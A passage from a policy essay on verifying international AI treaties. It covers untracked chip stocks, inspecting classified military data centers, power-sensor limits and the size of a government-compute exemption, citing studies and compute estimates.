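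Records of who bought the chips give a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, of which about 4.5 million have not been matched to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Sales records therefore can't rule out a very large secret site, although the unaccounted-for chips are not necessarily hidden or in one place.

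For smaller sites, these limits seem to me to be a reason to think declarations are useful. They are sometimes taken as a reason to think declarations are pointless, since nobody could tell whether they were complete.

If outsiders probably can't find a cluster of 1,000 chips, the owner's report is their best source. Many governments would report honestly, because a defector or a change of government can expose a false declaration years later.

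The search for old chips should get easier with time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to find hidden capacity only once, when the treaty begins. An exemption for military sites would undo this advantage, because new chips could keep entering sites where inspectors were not allowed to track them.

Better algorithms will make inspection harder, because developers will need fewer and fewer chips to reach any given level of AI capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore argues that states probably cannot prevent such a level from being reached forever. On this view, verification gives states time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences. It can probably do that for sites with thousands of chips, the only sites the study tries to cover, but not for a few servers on an army base.

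### Inspecting a classified data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a declaration of how a state uses its chips would include the models, data and code it most wants to protect. A declaration of ownership only describes a data center, though an enemy could still use its location to choose targets. The study suggests that a state could reduce that risk through deterrence and by shielding its sites.

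Counting chips shouldn't reveal much more than the declaration does. In American and Russian missile inspections under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Hosts have also escorted inspectors throughout their visits and searched their equipment on arrival. Baker concludes that governments can accept foreign inspectors being physically close to their secrets, as long as the inspectors can't access them. An army could let inspectors read serial numbers in a server room under similar restrictions.

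Checking what the chips compute is much harder, and nobody has a finished method. One idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is a small, separate computer cluster that both sides can trust. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the host controls everything that goes in or out of the room. The ministry's code and data go in, the cluster reruns random pieces of the reported work, and only a short answer, such as pass or fail, comes out. Sensors in the data center measure power use to check whether the reported work accounts for everything the chips did.

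This could protect military secrets quite well, but the measurements would be imprecise. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s had a 5% margin of error, Arden could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours. According to the study, a capable government will probably be able to defeat both the sensors and the security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

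Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate that work. They still think states could verify compliance with rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. Their approach combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data center with another data center that both sides have checked. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. A treaty might therefore be able to cover the data center where an army trains its models but not the drones that use them.

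Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. His team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more guarded in a post, warning that a method suitable for traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. Both views can be true, because most of the tools don't exist yet. A defence minister can reasonably refuse to rely on them today, but that justifies only delaying detailed inspections, not keeping the site off the list.

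States could avoid part of the problem by choosing better locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspectors who visit one may learn secrets about the other. It also recommends separating AI from other computing, since power measurements for a whole building reveal little about AI use if half the machines are doing something else. Arden's ministry site is on an army base, so it doesn't follow the first recommendation. Moving it would cost money, and the army would have to guard another place. But for little extra cost, the ministry could put its next data center somewhere inspectors could visit without going near the base.

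Koopmanschap and Barten worry little about declared sites, because someone can always cut the power if monitoring fails. But they set aside questions of sovereignty and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions matter a great deal on a military base, where inspectors can demand that the chips be turned off but the host's soldiers control the power.

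Armed forces would probably also want to suspend inspections in a crisis. START I let either side suspend almost the entire verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them from attack. Baker cites this as an example of security concerns shaping the rules. A similar clause for AI chips would be much riskier, since a large site could break the cap before the crisis ended. If drafters had to accept such a clause, they could require the chips to stay off until inspectors returned, although armed forces might want to use them even more during a crisis.

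### Why a small government share is still a large exemption

Companies own most of the hardware, so an exemption for governments can look minor. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. Epoch AI's newer count of 20.2 million chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, doesn't give a separate figure for governments.

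The 15% is a rough guide at best. It includes universities, which inflates the government share, and it may also be too high because, according to the study, companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. It could be too low because a project counts as private unless a government paid for more than a quarter of it, governments can rent company-owned machines through cloud services, and secret military systems are presumably missing.

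The argument would fail even with better data, because the number of exempt chips matters more than their share. Scher and colleagues make the same point about hidden chips. If governments owned only 1% of the 20.2 million chips, and each was as fast as an H100, those 202,000 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 84 minutes.

Governments' share of computing power can also change quickly. A treaty that exempted government systems in 2019 would have left out most of the computing power in the dataset. Companies have since pulled ahead because AI became valuable to them. But a government could buy or rent chips to catch up, which would weaken Trager and colleagues' case for a civilian treaty.

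An exemption small enough to be harmless would be of little use to an army, because even 32 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a year.
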